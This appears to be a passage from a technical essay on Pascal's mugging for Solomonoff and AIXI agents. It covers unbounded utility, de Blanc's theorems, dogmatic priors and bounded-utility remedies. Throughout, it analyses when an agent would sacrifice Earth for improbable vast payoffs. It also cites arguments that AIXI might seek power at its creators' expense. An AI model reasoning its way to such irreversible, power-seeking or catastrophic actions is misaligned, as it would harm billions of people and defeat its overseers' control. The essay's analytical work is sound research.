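Suppose program A describes the ordinary world. Program B contains all of A, plus 20 bits that, if the agent performs a certain action, create an enormous number of people somewhere it can never look. (Twenty bits is far too few for this, but it keeps the numbers small.) B starts 1,048,576 times less probable than A. Because B prints exactly the same observations as A, that ratio is unchanged after a century of observations. B may even have become more probable in absolute terms, since the observations will have eliminated many other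 programs and left A and B with a larger share of the total.

Some versions of the story make predictions the agent can check. If one program implies that the stranger's victims will appear in the sky tomorrow, a clear sky tomorrow refutes it. But another program may set the date a year from now, and specifying a later date often takes only a few more bits. An agent that refused a thousand muggers and saw no harm would have evidence against programs in which refusals have visible consequences, but not against programs in which all the deaths happen outside the agent's world.

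This doesn't contradict the theorems about how well Solomonoff induction learns, because they concern predictions of what the agent observes. Leike and Hutter note that, for a sequence that a deterministic program can produce, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. A and B predict the same sequence, so an agent that believes either one makes no wrong predictions. The difference between them matters only to an agent that cares about people it will never see. AIXI receives its rewards as part of its observations, so it places no value on a payoff that never reaches it.

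### The same problem without a mugger

A commenter named Mitchell pointed out that people can "pascal-mug" themselves without anyone making a threat, just by imagining that 3↑↑↑↑3 lives depend on whether they do some particular thing. He thought this was just as possible as a messenger arriving from outside the simulation to tell them so. Another commenter replied that a real mugger's words provide evidence, whereas an idle thought doesn't. Someone else suggested that the simulation's operators might have put the thought there.

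A Solomonoff agent's prior already includes programs that link vast payoffs to its actions, so the agent doesn't need to settle whether the thought is evidence. In some of these programs, the agent is rewarded for typing QWERTYUIOP, in others for not typing it, and in others for moving a chair. If the agent considers only payoffs of one fixed size, it will prefer the action with the highest total probability of securing one. It can rank its actions this way even if nobody ever speaks to it, though a threat may change the ranking.

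Suppose that the payoff is 10^(10^6) lives and that only two additions to the ordinary account of the world matter. One takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and creates those lives if Earth survives. The other takes 1,000,003 bits and creates them if the agent gives Earth up. The first is eight times as probable, so the agent protects Earth. The 8 billion people who live there have almost no effect on this choice, because their lives are negligible beside the roughly 10^698,970 expected lives from the payoff. If the two lengths were swapped, the agent would give up Earth just as confidently.

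The agent has some reasons to keep Earth. Destroying it is irreversible, and an agent that waits can usually still do it later. People on Earth might also discover something about the outside world that makes the payoff easier to reach. But the agent might be able to do that research without them, and it would then have less reason to keep them alive. There could also be worlds in which the payoff is available only for a short time, which would be a reason not to wait. Earth's survival therefore depends on the details of very improbable programs, though the agent isn't certain to destroy it.

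Andrew similarly complained that Yudkowsky had assumed that paying would help. If the stranger's claim is so uncertain, it might be just as reasonable to do the opposite of what he asks. Yudkowsky replied, "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." An agent that refuses to pay because of a tiny chance that paying would kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people is still basing its decision on that chance instead of on everything it knows about the ordinary world.

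### How the universal machine can change the answer

The choice of universal machine has little effect on whether vast payoffs outweigh Earth, but it can determine whether they lead the agent to protect Earth or give it up. If the constant in the invariance theorem is 2,000 bits, switching machines may make one description 2,000 bits longer and another 2,000 bits shorter, which can reverse any difference in length smaller than 4,000 bits. A change of 4,000 bits would still leave an expected payoff of 10^698,970 lives far larger than Earth's population, but it could reverse the three-bit difference that made the agent protect Earth.

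We can easily construct a machine, V, that reverses the choice made with the original machine, U. If a program for V starts with a 1, V runs the rest of it on U. If it starts with a 0, V accepts only one particular string, which is 999,990 bits long including the 0 and runs the program that rewards the agent for giving up Earth. All the lengths here leave out the bits that the programs share with the ordinary account. The program that rewards the agent for keeping Earth takes 1,000,001 bits on V, one more than on U. The program that rewards it for giving up Earth is now 11 bits shorter than that, and so 2,048 times as probable, so the agent gives up Earth.

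An agent that uses V might never observe anything that counts against that choice of machine. Every program for U is only one bit longer on V, and the program that V gives extra weight to can print the same observations as the ordinary account. The agent would therefore predict the weather or the motion of the planets about as well as an agent that uses U, even though the two would decide differently about whether to sacrifice 8 billion people. Someone who preferred U would need a reason other than its success at prediction. Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that the choice of universal machine was a big open question with no answer in sight.

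### Priors that enforce a policy

The machine that makes AIXI keep to a chosen policy has what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and the chosen one can be almost any that a computer could carry out. The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior and adds an environment that behaves exactly as that prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent departs from the policy, the rewards stop for good, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

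The new prior gives the added environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Every environment that had some weight before keeps some, so this is a legitimate universal prior. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent continues to assign a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, to disobedience leading to hell.

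Leike and Hutter scale the total value of any future to lie between 0 and 1. If the agent disobeys, the hell environment contributes nothing to its expected value. The remaining 1 per cent of the probability contributes at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if disobedience would bring the best possible future. AIXI therefore obeys as long as obedience has an expected value above 0.01. If the policy were to give up Earth on the first step, an expected value of even 0.02 under the ordinary prior would be enough for AIXI to carry it out.

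Common measures of an agent's performance don't show that anything has gone wrong. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different prior. They also prove that under some universal prior, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

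Pareto optimality is a weaker standard, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets this standard across the computable environments, because for any policy there are environments that reward it and punish its rivals. Policies of destroying Earth and of protecting it are therefore both Pareto optimal.

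The dogmatic prior works only if reward has an upper limit. An agent with unbounded utility might disobey because even a 1 per cent chance of a sufficiently vast payoff would be worth more than obedience. Leike and Hutter's theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the agent in Yudkowsky's argument. But that agent is more sensitive to its prior in another way. The dogmatic prior has to make hell about 99 per cent probable to control AIXI, whereas switching from U to V reversed the choice of Yudkowsky's agent without making either program more probable than 2^(−999,990).

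Leike and Hutter suggest that an extra incentive to explore could alleviate the problem for AIXI. An agent that sometimes departed from its policy would learn that doing so doesn't lead to hell. This works if the agent survives the experiment and can observe the result. But an agent that gave up Earth as an experiment couldn't reverse the decision, and if the promised lives were in another universe, it would never find out whether they existed.

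## When expected utility has no value

The comparisons so far have involved only one or two programs at a time, but a Solomonoff agent has to add up the contributions of all the infinitely many programs that fit its observations. If the payoffs grow faster than the weights shrink, the sum doesn't converge. Keeping Earth and giving it up then both have expected utilities that are infinite or undefined, so the agent can't rank its options at all, which is a different failure from ranking Earth too low.

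*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a draft note by Kaarel Hänni, describes a family of programs for which this happens. Each program starts with a complete copy of the agent's past observations and prints them. It then computes m↑↑↑m for some whole number m and simulates one long, happy human life that many times. Hänni assumes that repeating an identical life at a different time adds its full value again, and that the computer does its arithmetic in a workspace that isn't part of the real world.

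The programs differ only in m, and the part they share takes a fixed number of bits, C. Writing m in binary takes about log₂ m more bits, so Hänni gives each program a weight of 2^(−C)/m. The expected number of lives is then proportional to the sum of (m↑↑↑m)/m over every m, which grows without limit.

These weights need a small correction, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum and the weights in the universal prior never add up to more than 1. A program must also specify where m ends, which roughly doubles the bits that m needs and reduces the weight to about 2^(−C)/m². The expected utility sum still grows without limit. The payoff is only 4 lives when m is 2, but it is 3↑↑↑3 when m is 3, and dividing that by 9 makes no practical difference. C is large because each program contains the agent's whole history, but this doesn't make the sum finite either. A lifetime of high-quality video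 might take 10^16 bits, which would make the weight about 10^(−3 × 10^15), and a tower of five threes is more than enough to offset that.

In Hänni's programs the happy lives come about whatever the agent does, so every action has infinite expected utility. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, to show why such totals are useless for comparing options. The gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. As with Pascal's infinite reward, halving the chance of playing or doubling every prize doesn't change this value. Adding or subtracting Earth's 8 billion lives also leaves an infinite expectation unchanged.

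If the agent also counts suffering as negative, its expected utility has no value, not even an infinite one. A program needs only a few extra bits to simulate miserable lives instead of happy ones, so the sum has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part. An approximation that stopped after a limited number of programs would get a finite total for each option, but which total was larger could depend on where it stopped.

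### De Blanc's theorem

Hänni's agent values every extra life equally. A utility function that rises more slowly has the same problem if it is unbounded and a computer can calculate it, as de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*.

De Blanc represents the environment as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The input stands for something the agent could do, and the output stands for the result. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and is now considering another one, k. His theorem makes an assumption about its beliefs and an assumption about its values:

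- Every computable function that fits the known results has a positive probability. Given the program for such a function, a computer can calculate some positive number that its probability is sure to equal or exceed.
- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least as large as some unbounded function that a computer can calculate.

Solomonoff induction satisfies the assumption about beliefs, because a computer can measure a program's length without running it. Counting lives satisfies the assumption about values, and so does counting the digits in the number of lives. Even the height of the tower of threes needed to exceed the number of lives satisfies it, although that height grows very slowly. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of k doesn't converge.

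The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which are the longest times that Turing machines of each size can run before halting. With all programs numbered, B(x) is the largest output that any program up to number x gives for the input k, ignoring programs that never finish. De Blanc first shows that B exceeds every computable function f infinitely often. If it didn't, adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that was greater than B everywhere. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own number, so some program, number s, outputs F(s) whatever its input. B(s) is at least as large as that output, which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

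De Blanc next turns these programs into hypotheses about the environment. For each program, he constructs a function that returns the observed result for every input the agent has already tried. For any other input, the function runs the program on k and searches for a result whose utility is at least as large as the program's output. The search always succeeds because utility has no limit. So for every j, one of the first j programs yields a hypothesis under which the utility of k is at least B(j) in size.

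The agent gives these hypotheses low probabilities, but a computer can calculate from j a number q(j) such that each hypothesis built from the first j programs has a probability of at least 1/q(j). Since q is computable, B(j) exceeds q(j) for infinitely many values of j. For each of these values, the expected utility contains a term of size at least B(j)/q(j), which is more than 1. A sum can converge only if its terms shrink towards zero, so this one, with infinitely many terms larger than 1 in size, does not converge.

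### A proposed counterexample

A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to refute the theorem with an agent whose expected utility is finite. The agent's i-th hypothesis has probability 3/4^i and yields at most 2^i units of utility, however the agent acts. It therefore contributes at most 3/2^i to expected utility, and the contributions add up to at most 3, even though the utility has no upper limit.

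The arithmetic is right, but the agent has left out most of the hypotheses that the theorem requires. Commenters pointed out that de Blanc's agent must consider every computable function that fits its observations. Changing the outputs of a function on the post's list for inputs the agent has never tried produces another computable function that fits the same observations but isn't on the list. The post's author eventually conceded.

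One participant observed that an agent could keep an unbounded utility function if it could assign zero probability to hypotheses whose only support is that no observation has refuted them, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day but one. The universal prior doesn't allow the agent to rule them out in this way.

Another suggestion was to make each hypothesis less probable in proportion to its payoff. But the agent needs a probability for every hypothesis, and it may be unable to calculate the payoff because some programs never finish. For a related reason, one commenter thought people could easily oversell de Blanc's theorem, which depends on being able to calculate a minimum probability for a program without knowing whether the program describes a meaningful hypothesis. The theorem therefore shouldn't be applied to every possible prior, but the result still holds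 for Solomonoff induction, which sets a program's weight by its length alone.

### Extending the theorem to policies

The 2007 theorem concerns a single choice. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considered an agent that follows a policy and takes turns with its environment forever, as AIXI does. The agent's utility depends on its whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

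De Blanc's proof uses environments that reproduce the agent's history so far and then give it a sequence of perceptions with a very high utility, whatever the agent does. Some of these utilities again outgrow the penalties for program length. The expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined if utility has no upper limit, and negative infinity or undefined if it has no lower limit. If utility has neither limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose a policy.

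De Blanc acknowledged that his most questionable assumption was to define utility on perceptions. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the people themselves. The agent in Yudkowsky's argument, however, cares about victims in another universe whom it will never perceive. De Blanc noted that his theorem therefore doesn't cover such agents, though he thought the proof might extend to some of them.

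Hänni's programs fill part of this gap because their payoff consists of lives, whether or not the agent perceives them. For an agent that values something other than the number of lives, Hänni suggests a program that searches through possible universes, much like Wei Dai's, and then creates the one it finds. If the search has to simulate all the universes it rejects, it may create a great deal of suffering. To avoid this, the program would need a way to prove that a universe is good without simulating it, and Hänni leaves this problem open.

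De Blanc called a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest remedy. He also mentioned a smaller set of hypotheses, or a utility function that no computer can calculate. For example, he proposed valuing a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity, which has no upper limit, and stated that every policy would then have a finite expected utility. This is true for the prior he used as an illustration, in which program number i has a weight of about 2^(−i), but not for the universal prior. A short opening can instruct the computer to print the next 3↑↑↑3 bits of the program. Each program with this opening has a tiny weight, but together they have the weight of the opening alone, and nearly all of them print something with a complexity close to 3↑↑↑3. Openings that specify larger and larger numbers, as Hänni's programs do, make the expected complexity infinite.

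A scale that rises even more slowly would give expected utility a value, if every world contains a finite number of people. Suppose utility goes up by 1 each time the number of lives passes a threshold, and the agent gives a probability of less than 1/4 to passing the first threshold, less than 1/16 to the second, less than 1/64 to the third, and so on. Its expected utility is then less than 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. But de Blanc's first theorem implies that these thresholds must grow too fast for any computer to calculate. The agent would also be indifferent to any change in the number of lives that didn't cross a threshold, even the loss of 8 billion people.

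### Why predictions converge

Solomonoff induction uses the same infinite collection of programs to make predictions, yet its forecasts are well defined because each one is a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. A group of programs with a combined weight of one in a trillion can't change a forecast by more than one in a trillion, whatever the programs predict. The same group can change an expected utility by any amount, because the agent multiplies each program's weight by a payoff that may be larger than a trillion.

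In 1978 Solomonoff proved a strong guarantee about forecasts, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes as covering data from any computable probability distribution. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, states a general version. At each step, take the difference between the agent's probability and the true probability for every possible next symbol, square these differences, and add them up. The expected total over the whole record, however long it grows, is at most

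ln(1/w),

where w is the weight that the agent initially gave to the true distribution. If that weight is 2^(−K), the limit is about 0.69 × K.

The proof relies on the true distribution being one of the hypotheses the agent averages. The agent's probability for any record is therefore at least w times the true probability, so the ratio of the true probability to the agent's is at most 1/w. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* splits this ratio into one factor for each symbol, and the logarithms of these factors add up to at most ln(1/w). At each step, the expected logarithm is at least as large as the squared error, so the squared errors also add up to at most ln(1/w).

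Suppose the true distribution takes 1,000 bits to describe and produces an endless record of 0s and 1s. The limit is then about 693. An error in the probability of a 1 is also an equal error in the probability of a 0, so the formula includes its square twice, and the squared errors in the probability of a 1 add up to at most about 347. Each error of more than 10 percentage points adds more than 0.01 to that total, so the agent makes at most about 34,700 such errors, on average, in the whole record.

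Hutter extends the guarantee to decisions, but only if each decision has a loss between 0 and 1 and the agent's actions don't influence the environment. Someone who uses a weather forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella roughly satisfies both conditions. If the weather follows a distribution that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a person who knew that distribution would suffer a total loss of a million, the agent's expected loss is guaranteed to be at most about 54,000 higher.

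The limit on the extra loss does not protect Earth, because it rises with the largest loss that a single decision can cause, and an agent with unbounded utility has no largest loss. Giving up Earth also changes the environment, so the agent never sees what would have happened otherwise.

### Comparing options one world at a time

An agent may still be able to compare its options when an expectation is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* notes that some decision theorists keep unbounded utilities and look for ways to order gambles without assigning each one a number. A natural method is to find the difference between the options in each possible world first. The agent subtracts the utility of keeping Earth from the utility of giving it up, multiplies the difference by that world's probability, and then adds the results across worlds.

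This deals well with Hänni's original programs. The happy lives appear whatever the agent does, so the difference in utility between the two options is zero in each of those worlds. That leaves the ordinary account, in which giving up Earth would lose 8 billion lives. The agent therefore keeps Earth, even though the totals for both options are infinite.

But a few more instructions can make the happy lives depend on what the agent does. Suppose that, for every m, one program creates m↑↑↑m lives if the agent keeps Earth, and another creates the same number if it gives Earth up. Suppose also that the first program is always three bits shorter, and so eight times as probable. If the agent pairs the programs that have the same m, every pair favours keeping Earth. It could instead pair each program that rewards keeping Earth with the program for the next m that rewards giving it up. Every pair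 from m = 2 onwards then favours giving up Earth, because moving to the next m increases the payoff by far more than a factor of eight. Both pairings use the same worlds and probabilities.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a pair of lottery tickets that cause the same trouble. Ticket A is worth $1 with probability 1/8, $2 with probability 7/32, and $4 with probability 21/128. Each further prize is twice as large and three quarters as likely as the one before, so the ticket's expected value is infinite. If A is worth $1, ticket B is worth $2. Otherwise B is worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7.

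If A is worth $4, the expected value of B is 3/7 × 8 + 4/7 × 2, or about $4.57. B's expected value is higher whatever A is worth, so it seems worth paying a cent to exchange A for B. But the probabilities are symmetrical, so the same reasoning favors exchanging B for A, whatever B is worth. Someone who follows it pays a second cent to change back and ends up with the original ticket and two cents less.

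*Evaluating the Infinite* avoids arbitrary groupings by adding up the contribution of each utility level in order. This method can distinguish between infinite expectations. For example, a probability p of playing the St Petersburg gamble is worth p times as much as playing it for certain. In the example with the three-bit difference, the method favours keeping Earth, because the programs that reward keeping it are more probable at every level.

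The universal prior also contains programs that reward keeping Earth at some levels and giving it up at others. When payoffs rise as fast as Hänni's, each new level can outweigh all the earlier ones combined, so the option with the higher running total may keep changing. The definition of the prior doesn't ensure that one option eventually stays ahead. If neither does, adding up the levels in order doesn't rank the options.

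Consistency alone doesn't provide a value either. Bruno de Finetti developed a theory of the prices that an agent can regard as fair without exposing itself to a sure loss. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane point out that this theory guarantees that a consistent price exists for the difference between two gambles with unbounded payoffs, but generally narrows it down only to an interval. If the interval for exchanging Earth for the gamble includes both positive and negative prices, an agent could consistently prefer either option.

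### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance compares options without calculating expected values. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. A ticket with a 20 per cent chance of winning $100 dominates one with a 10 per cent chance of the same prize. Considered on their own, neither keeping Earth nor taking the stranger's gamble dominates the other, because keeping Earth gives a better chance of saving 8 billion people and the gamble gives a better chance of saving 10^(10^6).

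Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that this principle becomes much more powerful once an agent accounts for its uncertainty about the rest of the world. Consider a bet on a fair coin that saves three lives on heads and loses one on tails. Accepting the bet doesn't dominate refusing it, because refusing guarantees no loss. But suppose the agent cares about the total number of lives in the universe and is very unsure what that number is. If the probabilities are spread widely and smoothly enough, accepting the bet increases the chance that the total reaches any given level. Tarsney proves that any option with a higher expected value will dominate its alternative given enough of this background uncertainty. More uncertainty is needed when the advantage comes from a smaller chance of a more extreme payoff.

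A short calculation shows how much the case of Earth would require. Suppose that giving up Earth secures N lives with probability p and nothing otherwise. Let b be the number of lives elsewhere, and suppose, as Tarsney does, that b doesn't depend on the agent's choice or on whether the gamble succeeds. Keeping Earth makes the difference between missing and reaching a total of t if b falls short of t by no more than 8 billion. The gamble makes this difference if b falls short by no more than N and the gamble also succeeds. So giving up Earth can dominate only if, for every t,

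p × P(b falls short of t by at most N) ≥ P(b falls short of t by at most 8 billion).

The probability on the left can't exceed 1, so no range of 8 billion consecutive values of b can have a probability greater than p. In the million-bit story p is about 2^(−1,000,000), so the agent's uncertainty would have to be spread thinly over at least 10^301,040 lives. The universal prior is far more concentrated than that. If the ordinary account specifies how many lives there are elsewhere, it puts all its weight on a single value of b, and it is 2^1,000,000 times as probable as the stranger's version of it.

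An agent that followed only this principle would therefore be free to keep Earth, but it would generally also be free to give Earth up, because the gamble still tends to give a better chance of reaching the very highest totals. Tarsney regards this as the right result for such long shots, since he thinks an agent can rationally accept or refuse them.

An agent that was unsure enough about the population of the universe might have to accept a less extreme gamble. If it could exchange Earth for a one in 10^60 chance of securing 10^80 lives, its uncertainty would have to extend over only about 10^70 lives before giving up Earth could dominate. The result also assumes that b is independent of the gamble. This is doubtful for a Solomonoff agent, because the same programs determine both how many people exist elsewhere and whether the stranger is telling the truth.

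### McGee's bets

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that unbounded utility is irrational even if an agent can calculate the value of every bet it considers. He constructed a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. As Arntzenius and colleagues present it, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers an endless series of bets on when that will happen. The table gives the first four bets in units of utility.

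| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the coin never lands tails | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 9 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 21 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 45 if tails first comes on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

Every bet has a positive expected value, so the agent wants each of them. But suppose it accepts them all. If tails first comes on toss 1, it gains 3 from the first bet and loses 4 on the second. If tails first comes on toss 2, it gains 9 and loses 10. Whichever toss first lands tails, the agent loses 1 overall, and it also loses 1 if tails never comes. If one unit of utility is the value of everyone on Earth, the agent has given up Earth for nothing.

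The argument requires potential gains that increase without limit and someone who could deliver them. It also assumes that an agent that likes each bet must accept the whole infinite series. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this last assumption. In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may keep any finite number of pieces, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any particular piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others. But it doesn't follow that she should take them all, because she would do better to take none. She has no best choice, since she can always improve on a finite number of pieces by taking one more.

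In the same way, the agent can accept a finite number of McGee's bets. The expected gain from the first n bets is 2 − 1/2^n, which rises towards 2, whereas accepting every bet guarantees a loss of 1. Yudkowsky defended unbounded utility along similar lines in *Trust in Bayes*. He compared the bets to an offer of any whole number of dollars a person names, and argued that the person should not take nothing just because there is always a larger number to name.

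Neel Krishnaswami objected in the comments that this reply abandons the reason for calculating expected values. People evaluate bets separately because they expect good individual decisions to add up to a good overall result. He argued that suitable restrictions can guarantee this for bounded payoffs, even over infinitely many bets, but not for unbounded ones. He therefore thought that someone who insisted on unbounded payoffs could no longer rely on the ordinary methods of decision theory. Arntzenius and colleagues concede that an agent which decides about infinitely many offers one after another, and can't commit itself in advance, may ruin itself without making any irrational decision.

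Stopping after a finite number of bets also does little to protect Earth. If one unit is again the value of everyone on Earth, an agent that accepts the first ten bets has a 511 in 512 chance of losing Earth and a 1 in 1,024 chance of gaining something worth 3,069 Earths. This is a good bet by expected utility, and each further bet makes the expected gain slightly larger and the loss of Earth more likely.

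Some infinite selections have no expected value. The odd-numbered bets, for example, contribute 1.5, then −2.5, then 2.625, then −2.875, and the sum does not converge. Arntzenius and colleagues say that there is generally no answer to how such a selection compares with others, and they don't find this embarrassing. Their view is reasonable for a gambler who can choose a finite number of bets instead, because each finite selection has a definite value. A Solomonoff agent with unbounded utility doesn't have this alternative. Even if it refuses every bet and keeps Earth, Hänni's programs are still among its hypotheses, so the expected utility of that choice is also infinite or undefined.

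## Limiting how much utility there can be

If utility has both an upper and a lower limit, every option has a definite expected utility. As with forecasts, the less probable a group of programs is, the less it can change that value. De Blanc's theorems then don't apply, and nobody can offer McGee's series of bets, because its prizes have to grow past any limit. Someone who gives up premise 3 can therefore keep the universal prior and still maximise expected utility. Whether the agent keeps Earth depends on how much of the range between the two limits Earth's 8 billion lives take up.

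### Bounded rewards in AIXI

AIXI's utility is already bounded. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe its value function as the expected value of the sum γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γₜ is the discount on it. The rewards come from a finite set and the discounts have a finite sum, so the total is bounded.

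In one of the paper's examples, the rewards at successive steps are multiplied by discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is an even chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. If no reward can exceed 1, these discounts make every possible future worth at most 1, and a hypothesis with a probability of 2^(−1,000,000) can add no more than 2^(−1,000,000) to the value of any action. Yudkowsky's original argument therefore doesn't apply directly to AIXI.

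Gentler discounts give less protection. If each reward counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, the first hundred steps contain about 63 per cent of all the value the agent could ever receive. If the discount is one part in 10^80 per step, the first 8 billion steps contain about 8 × 10^(−71) of that value. The agent would then stake all its rewards for 8 billion steps on a one in 10^70 chance of full reward ever after. A version of AIXI with no discount but a fixed lifetime of 10^80 steps would make much the same choice.

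The limit also protects only AIXI's rewards, and the people on Earth matter to it only if they affect those rewards. Wyeth and Hutter mention an argument that AIXI would seek power to maximise its reward, even at its creators' expense and however they chose to reward it. It might therefore sacrifice Earth for quite probable gains, even if no stranger offered it a vast payoff.

The position of zero on the reward scale also matters. Some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output, and AIXI counts the missing steps as zero reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the probability of this as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that an agent that knows its true environment tries to avoid death if rewards run from 0 to 1, the standard scale, but seeks it if they run from −1 to 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward usually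 doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it turns a good reward of 0.9 into −0.1, which is worse than the zero the agent gets when dead. An agent with this scale would have a reason to destroy Earth if doing so would also end the agent.

### Universal agents with other goals

The agent in Yudkowsky's argument cares about people it will never observe, so AIXI's rewards can't represent that agent's values. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen (2012) proposed a formula that can. It lets utility depend on the agent's actions and on the program that runs the world, because together they determine everything that happens. The agent can then value lives in another universe that it never observes. Mennen warned that the sum over programs might not converge if utility were unbounded, and assumed a bounded range. Hänni's programs, with their ever-larger numbers of happy lives, then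 contribute no more than their total weight.

Even with bounded utility, the agent may have no best policy. Mennen gives an example with two actions, a and b. If the agent first takes b on step n, its utility is 1 − 1/n, and if it only ever takes a, its utility is 0. Waiting one more step to take b is always slightly better, so an agent that looks for the best future at each step waits forever and gets 0. Mennen suggests that the agent could pick a policy that comes within some tiny amount of the best possible value and stick to it.

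Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. They let utility depend on the agent's entire history of actions and observations, which need not include rewards. Continuity means that, for any margin of error, a long enough initial part of a history determines the utility of the whole history to within that margin. They show that an optimal policy exists under this condition.

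By a standard theorem, this requirement also implies that utility is bounded. There must be some number of steps, say a million, after which every history's utility is settled to within 1. The agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, so there are only finitely many histories of a million steps, and utility can't rise without limit. An agent that counted every life reported to it over an endless future wouldn't meet the requirement, because no finite number of steps would settle the final count. Wyeth and Hutter's generalisation is broad, but it doesn't cover an agent that satisfies premise 3.

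They also question whether the probability missing from AIXI's predictions, because some programs stop printing, is a chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance of what happens next and calculating expected utility with the Choquet integral, which assumes the worst continuation. If 5 per cent of the probability is missing and utility lies between 0 and 1, the values the two interpretations give a policy differ by at most 0.05. If utility has no upper limit, the Choquet integral can still be infinite, so assuming the worst about the missing probability doesn't remove the need for a bound.

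### What a bound does for Earth

A simple bounded scale for n lives is

U(n) = n/(n + H),

where H is the number of lives at which utility reaches one half. Utility rises with every extra life but never reaches 1. Suppose for now that there are no lives elsewhere, and that an agent that gives up Earth ends up with either a vast payoff or nothing. The payoff is worth almost exactly 1, so the agent gives up Earth if the probability of the payoff is greater than U(8 billion).

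| H | Value of Earth, and probability the gamble needs | Agent gives up Earth if the story costs fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.44 | 1.2 bits |
| 10^12 | 0.0079 | 7 bits |
| 10^20 | 8 × 10^(−11) | 34 bits |
| 10^80 | 8 × 10^(−71) | 233 bits |
| 10^(10^6) | about 10^(−999,990) | 3,321,895 bits |

With H = 10^10, the agent would give up Earth only if the stranger's story were almost as likely to be true as a coin is to land heads. With H = 10^80, it would give up Earth for a story that needed only 200 extra bits. The last two limits match those for an agent that counts all lives equally and is offered 10^80 or 10^(10^6) lives. Compared with Earth, even 3↑↑↑↑3 lives count for no more to the bounded agent than H + 8 billion lives would to an agent without a bound.

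If the stranger's story takes a million bits, the agent will refuse him unless H is above about 10^301,040, so almost any bound a person would think to write down is low enough. Gambles that rely on ordinary physics are harder to resist. A one in 10^60 chance of securing 10^80 lives is worth more than Earth once H exceeds about 8 × 10^69. If a designer sets H near 10^80 so that the agent cares about filling the galaxies with life, the agent would take this gamble.

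The limits in the table apply to one strange story at a time, but a bound on utility also limits their combined effect. Suppose that keeping Earth is better by d according to the ordinary accounts of the world, and that all other programs have a combined probability of w. Those programs can add at most w to the expected advantage of giving up Earth, so the agent keeps Earth if (1 − w) × d is greater than w. With H = 10^10, d is 0.44, and the agent is sure to keep Earth if w is below about 31 per cent. With H = 10^80, w would have to be below 8 × 10^(−71). An agent that gives every computable world some probability is unlikely to be that sure of the ordinary accounts, and its choice then depends on whether the other programs, taken together, favour keeping Earth or giving it up.

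In the LessWrong discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant objected that any bound is arbitrary, and that the mugging still works if the bound is high enough. The table supports the second point. But the bound need not be arbitrary, because an agent's attitude to long shots can determine it. Suppose an agent that maximises expected utility wouldn't give up Earth for a one in a trillion chance of anything, however good. Then a trillionth of the value of the best outcome can't exceed the value of Earth, so no outcome is worth more than a trillion Earths. In the formula, that makes H about 8 × 10^21. Anyone who is sure that no payoff could justify the gamble at those odds must either accept a bound like this or reject premise 4.

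### Rescaling an unbounded utility

Some contributors to LessWrong have suggested squeezing an unbounded utility f into a finite range, for example by replacing it with f/(f + 1). This preserves the order of outcomes, since a larger f always gives a larger result. The change can seem to get rid of the mugging while keeping the agent's values.

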